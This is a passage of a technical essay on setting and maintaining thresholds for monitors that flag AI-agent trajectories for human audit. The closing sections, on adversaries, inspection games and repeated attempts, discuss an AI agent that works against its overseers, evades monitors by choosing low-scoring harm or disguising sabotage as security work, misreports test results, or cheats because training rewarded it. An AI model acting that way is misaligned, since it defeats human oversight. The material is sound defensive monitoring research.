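Gao's rule is to abstain when the data cannot support a threshold. The alternative is to assume a shape for the ROC curve and extend it to false-positive rates too low to measure. *Logit ROCs* (Staley, Bhatt and Stastny, 2026), published by Redwood Research, proposes that the logit of a monitor's recall is a linear function of the logit of its false-positive rate. The logit of a rate x is the logarithm of its odds, ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). If the relationship holds, a team can measure recall at two higher false-positive rates, draw a straight line through the logits and read off recall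 at a much lower rate.

The example's curve comes from bell curves, so it is not exactly straight in logits. Extending a logit line along it shows how much a slightly wrong shape matters:

| Rates used to draw the line | Predicted recall at 0.5% | Predicted recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| True recall | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Extrapolating from 1% to 0.5% loses little accuracy. Extrapolating from 5% to 0.1% gives an estimate less than half the true recall, even though the line fits both measured points perfectly. Real monitors may follow the logit line more closely than this example does, but a team with no data below 5% cannot check. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) reports a similar error in simulations with 300 cases in each group. When the true curve did not fit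 the scale a method assumed, one version underestimated recall at low false-positive rates and another did so at high ones.

A line through the ROC curve predicts recall but doesn't give the score to use as the threshold. To find that score, a team has to extrapolate the distribution of benign scores. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) develops a method that assumes the data follow bell curves and has no minimum sample size. It is meant for cases such as a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the group whose errors matter most, where the order-statistic method would need 59.

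In the example, if benign scores do follow a bell curve, estimating their mean and spread from about 360 scores would locate the 0.5% threshold as precisely as counting down from the highest of 2,000. But suppose 1 benign trajectory in 200 is an authorised security test that scores around 4. A sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none of these tests. The bell curve would then appear to fit, but the real false-positive rate would be nearly double the limit.

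Extrapolation is therefore reasonable for comparing monitors or estimating how many reviewers to hire, especially over a short distance. It is a poor basis for a threshold that blocks agents automatically, where Gao's abstention is safer. A review team rarely has to choose between the two, because it can rank the day's trajectories and audit the top 500 without any calibration.

### Mislabelled calibration cases

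All of these methods assume that the calibration cases labelled benign are in fact benign. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. A strict threshold is very sensitive to such errors, because a few harmful cases mislabelled as benign can make up most of the highest scores. The table assumes that the team sets its threshold at the tenth-highest score among 2,000 cases labelled benign.

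| Harmful cases labelled benign | Typical threshold | True false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 0.50% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 2.66 | 0.39% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 2.93 | 0.17% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 3.79 | 0.01% | 0.10 |

If 5% of the cases labelled benign are harmful, the monitor loses almost four fifths of its recall. The false-alarm rate stays far below its limit, so a team that checks only that rate won't notice the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who also found that ignoring label errors makes the control of false alarms too strict and increases misses.

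Errors in the other direction make the threshold too low. Labellers may mistake alarming but harmless trajectories, which tend to have high scores, for harmful ones and remove them from the set. If they removed half of the benign trajectories above 2.58, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest remaining score would give a false-positive rate of about 0.75%, or 750 false alarms a day.

A team generally can't correct for labelling errors by estimating their rate from the same data. Zhang and colleagues show that if some cases labelled harmful look just like benign ones, the labels may be wrong or some harm may really look benign, and both explanations can produce exactly the same data. Their method distinguishes the two by assuming that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of chosen features, as it is in the example. It then estimates the error rates and the true groups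 together, and in their experiments it came close to the results with correct labels. The method also assumes that, within each group, labelling errors don't depend on what a case looks like, which would be false if labellers made mistakes mainly on alarming cases.

Rereading is simpler for a single threshold. Only cases near the top of the ranking affect the tenth-highest score, so a second reviewer can check the 20 or 30 highest-scoring trajectories labelled benign, along with the high-scoring ones labelled harmful. With 100 hidden harmful cases, the reviewer would have to read further down the ranking until they had confirmed ten benign trajectories.

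Harmful trajectories mislabelled as benign are less of a problem in random real traffic than in a test collection. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 unlabelled trajectories has only about a one-in-five chance of containing a harmful one. The organisation would do better to treat all 2,000 as benign than to use a carefully built test set in which 1 benign label in 100 is wrong.

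## Checking the threshold once the monitor is running

A threshold that suited last month's data can stop working when the traffic, the monitored model or the monitor changes. The team can see how many cases the monitor flags and what reviewers find in them, but not how many harmful cases it misses, because nobody reviews unflagged cases.

### What the flag count shows

As calculated earlier, the monitor in the example flags an average of about 500 trajectories a day, with a standard deviation of about 22 if trajectories are independent. Nearly every day's count should fall between about 440 and 570. A count of 700 is almost nine standard deviations above the average, so something has changed.

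Real trajectories often come in batches of similar tasks, and a monitor that flags one will probably flag the rest. If flags always came in groups of ten, there would be about 50 groups a day, with a standard deviation of about 7 groups, or 71 flags. A day with 700 flags would then happen by chance once or twice a year. In general, groups of m flags multiply the standard deviation by the square root of m, compared with independent flags. Measuring the spread over several weeks of real counts is safer than calculating it.

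The number of flags can change for several reasons. Traffic may have grown by 40%, or benign scores may have risen by just 0.12 on average. The company may also have started monitoring more of its agents, as Anthropic did when it extended monitoring to most other internal agent use (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Dividing flags by trajectories accounts for growth in traffic. Keeping records that link each verdict to the monitor version that produced it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends, helps with the other causes.

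Some important changes barely affect the count:

| Change | Flags per day | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 505 | 0.47 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 1,900 | 0.66 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 108 | 0.28 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 501 | 0.14 |
| Twice as many harmful trajectories | 509 | 0.47 |

Benign trajectories produce 99% of the flags, so the number of flags depends mostly on how benign trajectories score. If harmful trajectories become harder to recognise, recall can fall by more than two thirds while the number of flags drops by about four. Reviewers would notice that they were confirming about 10 harmful trajectories a week instead of 33, but they would see the same drop if harmful trajectories had become rarer and recall had not changed.

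Unusually low flag counts need an alert too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering. Anthropic later had a model reread the chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke the system. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Counting flags daily for each stream of traffic could reveal such a gap much sooner, if the stream normally produces some flags.

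### Random audits of unflagged cases

The direct way to measure missed harm is to audit a random sample of unflagged trajectories. The example has about 99,500 of these a day, of which 5.3 are harmful, so a reviewer would have to open almost 19,000 on average to find one harmful trajectory. At 50 random audits a day, that would take about a year and cost $1.8 million.

If those 50 audits came out of the existing 500, reviewers would stop reading the 50 lowest-scoring flags, which contain about one harmful trajectory a week. The team would give up roughly 50 catches a year to find one miss. To estimate the number of misses to within about 50%, the team would need to find around 16 of them, which would take 300,000 audits, or 600 days of work for the whole team.

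A small random sample can still rule out a very bad failure. If a year of these audits found no harmful trajectories, the team could be 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than about 16 a day. The audits would also expose a large new problem quickly. If the monitor started missing 1,000 harmful trajectories a day, 50 random audits a day would find one about every two days.

Auditing more heavily where misses are likely finds more of them. About 1,780 unflagged trajectories a day score between 2 and 2.58, and roughly 1 in 800 of them is harmful, so fifty audits a day in this band would find a miss about every 16 days. But the band contains only 2.2 of the 5.3 daily misses, and auditing it won't reveal an attack that the monitor scores as ordinary work.

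*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises sampling the kinds of cases where the monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results back to the real mix of traffic. The weights can be very large. If the team divides its 50 daily audits equally between this band and everything below it, a single miss found below the band in a year of audits would add almost 11 misses a day to the estimate, twice the true total.

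Another option is to search old transcripts again with better tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one such search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The search found a January incident only in August.

### Planted test cases

The team can estimate recall with far fewer audits by planting harmful cases. If it adds 200 synthetic harmful trajectories over a month, the monitor should flag about 94 of them, so the estimate takes about 94 audits instead of hundreds of thousands. The measured recall will usually be within 7 percentage points of the true recall for cases of that kind.

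OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, according to GovAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how many reach a person, and later filters can discard flagged cases. GovAI recommends reporting the share of attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check the queues for discarded flags and past incidents for slow reviews. It also warns that such findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring.

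Planted cases can also test the reviewers, if they can't tell the planted cases from real ones. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into security operations centres, where analysts watch a network for intrusions. It scores the analysts separately on identifying the attacker and victims and on working out what the attacker did. A reviewer of AI agents could similarly notice that a trajectory is suspicious but misjudge what the agent was doing.

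The recall estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted attacks resemble real ones. If the planted trajectories in the example had an average score of 3.5, measured recall would be 0.82, but recall on real harm would still be 0.47. Unrealistic planted attacks are still useful for detecting change. If recall on the same planted set drops from 0.82 to 0.60 overnight, the monitor or the model has probably changed in a way that matters.

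### Learning only from audited cases

Audits produce a steady supply of labelled cases, but resetting the threshold on them would make it too high. In the example, every audited benign trajectory scored above 2.58. A new threshold that 0.5% of these exceed would be about 4.06. The monitor would then flag three trajectories a day, and recall would fall to 6%.

Recall figures calculated from audited cases are also misleading. The current threshold appears to catch all harm, because the data contain only harm that it caught. If the threshold were raised to 3.09, recall would appear to be 59% but would actually be 28%. The data also can't show how much more harm a lower threshold would catch.

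Retraining the monitor on audited cases causes a related problem. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied it in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, using more than 75 million real online card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day. Labels for those cards arrived immediately. In the main experiments, labels for all other transactions arrived a week later, after cardholders had had time to dispute them.

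They trained one classifier only on the investigators' labels and others on the delayed labels or on both. The classifier trained on investigated cases was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, but it was better at picking the riskiest cards than the standard classifiers trained on delayed labels alone or on all the labels pooled together. Investigated cases are therefore useful for ranking the highest-risk cases but unreliable for ranking the rest.

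The usual correction for a biased sample, which gives more weight to under-represented cases, made the results worse. Investigators were most likely to have checked the transactions most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave those transactions the least weight. Training separate classifiers on the two kinds of labels and averaging their outputs worked better than pooling the data. When the researchers introduced an abrupt change in the transactions, the averaged classifier lost 7.7% of its precision on the checked cards, compared with 12.5% for the one trained on delayed labels alone.

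A monitoring team can copy the separate training, but it has no equivalent of the cardholder who disputes a payment a week later, so it has to get that information from random audits and planted cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that investigators would agree to check transactions that were probably genuine, since each one displaces a riskier case. A team that wants random audits should therefore reserve time for them instead of leaving the choice to reviewers.

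### When reviewers miss the harm

A flag is useful only if the reviewer recognises the harm. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful trajectories they open, the example's recall of 0.47 becomes 0.38 for the whole process. At that rate, reviewers close nearly one harmful trajectory a day as benign, and these mistakes end up in the data for the next calibration.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alarms make reviewers less accurate. The analysis covered 51 participants, recruited mostly from a university, who each judged 50 simulated security alarms. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The median participant recognised 83% of real attacks in the group with fewer false alarms and 86% in the group with more, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.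 The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer.

Median precision was much lower in the second group (0.33) than in the first (0.80). The base rate again explains most of that gap. If both groups had wrongly escalated a fifth of the false alarms, precision would have been about 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The extra time is better evidence of a burden on reviewers.

Neither group faced a false-flag rate close to the example's 99%. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) on malicious emails, in which detection did get worse at that rate.

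Research on visual search also suggests that people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, in effect raising their own threshold, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Miss rates in this literature rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets are rare. If reviewers missed 35% of the harmful trajectories they opened, recall for the whole process would be 0.31.

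These figures may overstate the problem for monitoring. Smaller studies in the analysis tended to find larger effects, which can indicate publication bias, and glancing at an image is very different from reading a transcript for 15 minutes. But most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and harm is rarer than that among the flags in the example. Professional searchers were also not significantly less affected than novices.

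Telling people after every case whether they were right made them more reluctant to report targets, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the low-prevalence effect stubborn.

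Planted cases could make harm less rare for reviewers. Adding 25 harmful trajectories a day that the monitor flags would raise the harmful share of flags from 0.9% to about 5.6%, but would use 25 audits a day. Breaks may also help if reviewers miss rare harm mainly because their minds wander, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

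### After a model update

A monitor that reads activations depends on how one version of a model represents information internally. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

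Quantization did little harm. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven became unusable by Duan's standard, with an AUROC below 0.70. The effect also depended on what the probe was looking for. These results cover both kinds of update:

| What the probe detects | Tests with a large AUROC drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
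|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −0.07 |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −0.10 |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −0.12 |
| Requests the model should refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −0.03 |

For high-stakes situations, AUROC hardly changed, but recall at a strict threshold fell by 12 percentage points. The recall figures are rough because a 1% false alarm rate allows only one or two false alarms in a test set this size. But a team that checked only AUROC after an update could easily miss such a loss.

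Most of the lost performance was recoverable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and used the results to translate the new activations into the old form. In a further test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but a repair counted as successful if it recovered just half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. A successful repair does not guarantee that the old threshold still gives a 0.5% false-positive rate. After any fine-tuning, the team should rerun its calibration and planted cases before relying on the old threshold.

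Monitors that read text depend less on a particular model version, but their thresholds can still become outdated when a new model writes or behaves differently.

### False alarms concentrated on one group

One group of users or tools can have a much higher false-positive rate than the rest while the overall rate stays within its limit, as happened with Gao's Slack tasks. Suppose a security team runs 2,000 of the example's 100,000 daily trajectories, and its benign trajectories score 1 on average instead of 0. To keep the total at about 500 flags, the organisation has to raise the threshold to 2.65. The security team's trajectories then account for a fifth of all flags. The team's false-positive rate is 4.9%, compared with 0.4% for everyone else, and the higher threshold lowers recall on everyone else's harmful trajectories from 0.47 to 0.44.

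Gao notes that a deployment could instead limit the rate in the worst-affected group, or give each group its own budget. Each group then needs its own calibration set, with at least 598 benign cases for a 0.5% limit, as calculated earlier.

Separate thresholds can also catch more harm overall. If harmful trajectories have an average score of 2.5 in every group, a score of 2.65 from the security team is about one-eighth as strong evidence of harm as the same score from another group. If harm is also equally common in every group, the most efficient threshold for the security team is about 3.96. The team would then get three false alarms a day instead of 99, and recall in the other groups would return to 0.47.

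However, recall within the security team would be only 7%, so an agent that could make sabotage look like security work would probably escape detection. The list of authorised tests suggested earlier would reduce the false alarms without creating this gap.

### More flags than reviewers can audit

When flags suddenly exceed the budget, reviewers should open a random 20 of them before anyone changes the threshold. On a normal day, a sample of 20 has about a one-in-six chance of including a harmful trajectory. If the compromised tool described earlier caused the increase, about ten of the 20 would be harmful, and raising the threshold could leave other harmful trajectories unflagged during an emergency.

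Suppose the sample looks normal and the cause is a 40% rise in traffic, with 14 harmful trajectories a day instead of 10. The monitor flags 707 trajectories, but reviewers can still audit only 500.

| Response | Harmful trajectories audited | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 2.69 | 5.9 a day | Nobody reads the lower-scoring flags |
| Audit a random 500 flags | 4.7 a day | Reviewers skip some of the highest scores |
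| Queue every flag | 6.6 for each day's traffic, but late | The backlog grows by 207 a day |

Raising the threshold catches the most harm without delay. Reviewing a random sample of everything the monitor flagged catches less harm, but it gives an unbiased picture of the flags, which helps the team find out what changed.

A queue loses no flags at first, but after five days it holds more than 1,000, or two days of work. It doesn't clear when traffic returns to normal, because the usual 505 flags a day already take all the reviewers' time. With the slightly higher threshold of 2.61, clearing it would take more than three weeks. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring flags, the lowest-scoring ones may wait indefinitely.

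If no one deliberately chooses which alerts get reviewed, reviewers will choose for themselves. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may ignore further alerts after too many false ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests two measures that would reveal this: the share of alerts that never receive a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. When people read only a tiny share of flags, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports of Anthropic, how those flags are chosen matters more than the monitor's threshold.

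The team can also combine two of these responses. If reviewers audit the 450 highest scores and a random 50 of the other 257 flags, they lose only about one catch every five weeks compared with auditing the top 500. In return, they keep some information about the flags just below the cut-off, which they will need to decide whether to lower the threshold again.

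## Where AI control research and detection theory disagree

Researchers in AI control and in detection theory both try to catch as much harm as possible without flagging more cases than reviewers can handle. Pramod and colleagues follow AI control research in treating the audit budget as fixed and maximising detection within it, as the Neyman-Pearson rule does. With 500 audits a day, both approaches give a threshold of about 2.58 in the example. Researchers in the two fields disagree about how much safety a recall of 0.47 provides and whether 500 audits is the right number.

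### Harm from a fixed distribution or from an adversary

Classical detection theory treats harmful cases as draws from a fixed distribution, like the example's bell curve with a mean of 2.5. AI control researchers allow for the possibility that an AI system works against its overseers and prefers harmful actions they are unlikely to notice. Against such a system, average recall overstates safety. Suppose half of the harmful trajectories in a test set have scores averaging 3.5 and the other half have scores averaging 1.5. As calculated earlier, a threshold of 2.58 catches 82% of the easier half and 14% of the harder half. The monitor therefore catches 48% of the harmful trajectories in the test set, but it would catch only 14% if an adversary always chose the harder kind.

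Pramod and colleagues similarly argue that any written safety specification is incomplete, because nobody can list every harmful intent in advance. They expect results on their own benchmark to overestimate real safety because adversaries can always try something new.

Detection theorists have worked on this problem since the 1960s. A minimax test is the rule with the smallest worst-case error, and *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) explains how to construct one. The designer defines a set of possible benign distributions and a set of possible harmful ones, then looks for the pair that is hardest to tell apart, called the least favourable distributions. The best rule against that pair is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test. If no other pair in the two sets makes this rule perform worse, a condition called a saddle point, then its error against the least favourable pair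 is an upper bound on its error against every pair.

In the example, suppose the team knows only that the mean harmful score is between 1.5 and 3.5. The least favourable mean is 1.5, because it is closest to the benign scores. With false positives limited to 0.5%, the threshold stays at 2.58, and the team can promise a recall of only 0.14, although it may hope for 0.47.

Under the expected-cost rule, the threshold does change when the team prepares for a more evasive adversary. If a catch is worth $100,000, an audit costs $100 and there are enough reviewers, the threshold rises from 2.17 to 2.29 and flags fall from about 1,500 to 1,100 a day. The team audits less because harmful items now score lower, which makes a score of 2.17 weaker evidence of harm.

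Minimax tests can also protect against a few unrepresentative observations. In 1965, Peter Huber showed that if an unknown fraction of observations are arbitrary outliers, the best test clips each observation's likelihood ratio. Suppose a monitor multiplies the ratios of a trajectory's messages, and five messages each have a ratio of 10. Together they multiply the odds of harm by 100,000, but an unusual sixth message with a ratio of 1/100,000 would cancel that increase. If the monitor clips every ratio to between 1/10 and 10, the six messages together multiply the odds by 10,000.

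This protection lowers recall. If the team also wants to guard against benign scores averaging up to 0.2 instead of 0, the threshold has to rise to about 2.78. If the benign mean is really 0 and the harmful mean really 2.5, recall then falls from 0.47 to 0.39 and about 225 of the 500 audits go unused. Critics often call minimax designs too pessimistic, and Fauß and colleagues agree that they can be if the sets of possible distributions are too large. If the sets overlap, some harmful cases may look exactly like benign ones, and the guarantee is worthless. In the example, an adversary's harmful trajectories that scored like ordinary work would have a 0.5% chance of being flagged, the same as benign ones.

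According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a minimax test may not exist when the designer defines the sets of possible distributions by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ.

A less pessimistic approach is to assume that the adversary loses something by changing its behaviour. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) studies a detector facing an attacker who weighs that loss against the chance of detection. The resulting ROC curve is below the classical one, so a strategic attacker still reduces recall, but a detector designed for such an attacker does better than one that isn't.

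AI control researchers are right that a team can learn little about an adversary from a single average. But much of the misbehaviour people find in coding agents, such as misreporting test results, may not involve any attempt to evade a monitor, so worst-case recall is a poor estimate of how much of it a team will catch. Fauß and colleagues recommend estimating unknown quantities where possible and using minimax designs otherwise. A team can estimate recall for common kinds of misbehaviour from confirmed cases. For deliberate sabotage, which it may never have seen, it should report recall separately for each kind of planted attack and rely on the lowest figure.

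### Prevalence when the actor responds

The expected-cost rule requires a prevalence, such as the example's 1 in 10,000. If the actor behind the harm adjusts to the monitor, prevalence depends partly on the threshold. In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) argue that decision theory is unsuitable for configuring these systems because it assumes that hackers don't react to the settings. In their model, firms usually have lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Their journal paper, *Configuration of Detection Software*, extends the comparison to fraud in areas such as tax and financial services.

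Game theorists have studied a closely related problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another player is following rules that the player may want to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents this as an extension of hypothesis testing in which the other player chooses whether the harmful hypothesis is true.

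Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and checking a passenger costs €1.50. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone:

- Inspectors check 5% of passengers, the fare divided by the fine. At that rate, travelling without a ticket costs €3 on average, the same as buying one.
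- 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket, the cost of a check divided by the fine. At that rate, a check brings in €1.50 on average, exactly what it costs.

If checks cost half as much, fare dodging would fall to 1.25%, although inspectors would still check 5% of passengers. Prevalence is a result of the game, so a planner who measured it once and treated it as fixed would get the wrong answer. If inspectors stopped checking because they saw little fare dodging, it would soon increase. A monitoring team could make the same mistake by raising its threshold after a quiet month.

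A team may prefer to prevent violations rather than reach this balance. If an actor gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if the team detects it, the violation isn't worthwhile when

probability of detection > d ÷ (b + d).

If an actor's loss is four times its gain, the team has to detect more than 1 violation in 5 to deter it. Choosing trajectories at random, the team would have to audit 20,000 a day. The example's monitor reaches the required recall of 0.20 at a threshold of 3.34, with about 42 false alarms a day. If the loss equals the gain, the team has to detect more than half of violations, which takes a threshold of 2.50 and over 620 audits a day, more than the reviewers can do. At the current recall of 0.47, the team deters only actors whose loss would be at least 1.13 times their gain. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful trajectories they open, that ratio rises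 to about 1.66.

The result depends on the actor knowing the detection rate. Avenhaus also considers an inspector who can choose the false-alarm rate and announce it credibly. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate that still deters violations. The same threshold would therefore be more useful if the actor knew its detection rate but not how to avoid detection.

A team can also raise the penalty instead of auditing more. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes the penalty among the defender's choices, but a higher penalty also lowers the defender's payoff. For example, a hospital that heavily fines staff for improperly viewing patient records may make them fearful and less productive.

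Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, defend decision theory against Cavusoglu and Raghunathan. They show that when one side moves first and the other has a single best response, a decision-maker who predicts that response reaches the same answer as a game theorist. A team can avoid the mistake of assuming a fixed prevalence by estimating how prevalence would change at each threshold. Decision theory is harder to apply when both sides choose at the same time and neither has a predictable best move.

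The expected-cost rule can also include a strategic attacker in other ways. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) assigns a cost to investigating each alarm and picks the threshold that minimizes loss when the attacker knows the threshold and responds as harmfully as possible. A low threshold can also reduce the damage each attack does. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) points out that it forces attackers to give up some effectiveness to stay hidden. Recall doesn't measure this benefit, because the monitor may still miss the weaker attack.

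Game theory requires information that a monitoring team may not have either. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede that attackers' gains and losses are difficult to estimate, more so than the probability of an attack. For an AI agent, it is unclear what would count as a gain or a penalty. A person misusing an agent may fear losing an account or a job, but an agent that cheats because training rewarded cheating may not weigh the risk at all. If so, the threshold of 3.34 would not deter the agent and would catch only 2 of the 10 harmful trajectories a day.

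Prevalence is a reasonable basis for setting the threshold when harm is accidental, but it is unreliable for sabotage. When reviewer capacity limits how many alarms the team can check, the team can set its threshold at 2.58 without knowing the prevalence or the actor's incentives, as long as harm is rare.

### Random or predictable audits

In audit games, reviewers usually do best by choosing at random what to check. Suppose an agent could misuse a production database for a gain of 9 or a test environment for a gain of 3, and reviewers have time to check only one of them. If the agent loses 6 when caught, reviewers have to check the database at least 60% of the time and the test environment at least 33% of the time to deter misuse. These add up to 93%, so a random choice between the two can deter both kinds of misuse, whereas always checking the database would leave the test environment unprotected.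 If the agent loses only 3 when caught, the required probabilities are 75% and 50%, which add up to 125%, so a single check can't deter both.

This example is a small version of the model by Blocki and colleagues, in which the defender commits to public audit probabilities and the adversary then picks its best target. The defender can reveal the probabilities but must keep each day's draw unpredictable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, some of whom may lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) designs audits of several agents at once to perform well even if the agents settle into the equilibrium worst for the auditor.

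Random timing works similarly. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a few inspections to spread over many periods. If the inspector can commit to the right random schedule, the other side follows the rules as long as any inspections remain.

The threshold can also be random. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) describes earlier research finding that a random threshold may force a strategic attacker to use less efficient attacks. In the example, the monitor could randomly apply a threshold of 3.09 to about 55% of trajectories and 2.33 to the rest, for the same average of 505 flags a day. A harmful trajectory scoring 2.5 would then have about a 45% chance of being flagged instead of no chance. But overall recall would fall from 0.47 to 0.41, because the monitor would skip some high scores to flag lower ones. That is a considerable loss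 if few harmful trajectories come from someone who knows the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds for Gemini's misuse monitoring. Fixed rules are easier to build, debug and reason about. Users also don't get another chance to evade the monitor by resubmitting the same request. However, a fixed budget might require some randomness.

Whether to flag at random depends on what a flag does. Suppose the monitor flags a random quarter of the cases with a certain score, and a user submits the same harmful request four times. If a flag only blocks the request, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the four gets through, so randomness helps the user. If a flag leads a person to investigate the user, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the four starts an investigation, compared with no chance if the monitor left all cases with that score unflagged.

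Fixed thresholds therefore suit automatic blocking, while some randomness is useful in audits that have consequences. Even with a fixed threshold, the outcome is partly random if the monitor is a language model whose ratings of the same request vary. To get the full benefit of a fixed rule, the team would have to store each request's score and reuse it if the request is repeated.

The 50 random daily audits of unflagged trajectories described earlier would deter almost no one by themselves. Each unflagged trajectory has a 0.05% chance of being audited, so the audits would deter only an actor who stood to lose about 2,000 times the possible gain.

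### One attempt or many

Recall measures the chance of catching a single harmful trajectory, but an agent may need several to do serious damage, or may misbehave repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n is

1 − (1 − recall)^n.

At a recall of 0.47, the monitor catches at least one of three attempts with a probability of 0.85. Kramár and colleagues use the same formula from the attacker's side, to calculate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Both probabilities increase with the number of attempts:

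| Independent attempts | Monitor catches at least one | Monitor misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

For a slow project that needs many harmful steps, the middle column matters most, because catching one step can lead the team to stop the agent and search its earlier work. Modest recall may then be enough. If any single success would be a disaster, the last column matters, and each further attempt raises the chance that one goes undetected.

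A monitor has only one chance to catch a single irreversible act, such as sending stolen data to an outsider. To catch it 85% of the time, the monitor in the example would need a threshold of about 1.46, which would produce around 7,200 flags a day, more than 14 times what the reviewers can audit. Even if the monitor flagged the act, an audit afterward might come too late.

The figure of 0.85 is also correct only if the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor misses one attempt because it doesn't recognise that kind of harm, it will probably miss the next one too. In the earlier mix of easy and hard harmful trajectories, an agent's three attempts might all be of the same kind. The monitor would then catch at least one attempt 99% of the time if they were easy and 36% of the time if they were hard, for an average of 0.68. If the attempts were so similar that the monitor always caught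 all or none of them, the probability of catching at least one would stay at 0.47 however many there were.

If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful trajectories they open, rather than all of them, the chance of confirming at least one of three independent attempts falls from 0.85 to 0.76.

This is a reason to measure repeated attempts directly. A team can plant groups of related harmful trajectories instead of isolated ones and count how often reviewers confirm at least one in a group. Unlike a single recall figure, the result shows how correlated the misses are.

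### Whether the budget is given or chosen

AI control evaluations often audit a share fixed in advance, such as the 2% mentioned earlier. This makes results easy to compare, because researchers don't have to agree on how bad a miss is. Detection theorists object that the choice of share still implies a judgment about this, as any choice of threshold does.

In the example, auditing 2% of trajectories means 2,000 audits a day and a threshold of about 2.06. A trajectory at that threshold has about a 1 in 1,340 chance of being harmful, so the budget makes sense only if a catch is worth at least 1,340 audits. If 2% of trajectories were harmful instead of 0.01%, the same budget would put the threshold at about 2.36, where a trajectory has about a 1 in 4 chance of being harmful and a catch needs to be worth only about four audits. Auditing a fixed 2% can therefore be a very cautious policy or a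 lax one, depending on how common harmful trajectories are. Researchers who report results at a fixed share could use one line of arithmetic to add the value of a catch that it implies at a realistic prevalence.

AI control researchers can reply that staffing is fixed in the short run. The exact value of a catch then doesn't affect the daily threshold, as long as it is high enough to justify using every available audit. That value matters when managers decide how many reviewers to hire.

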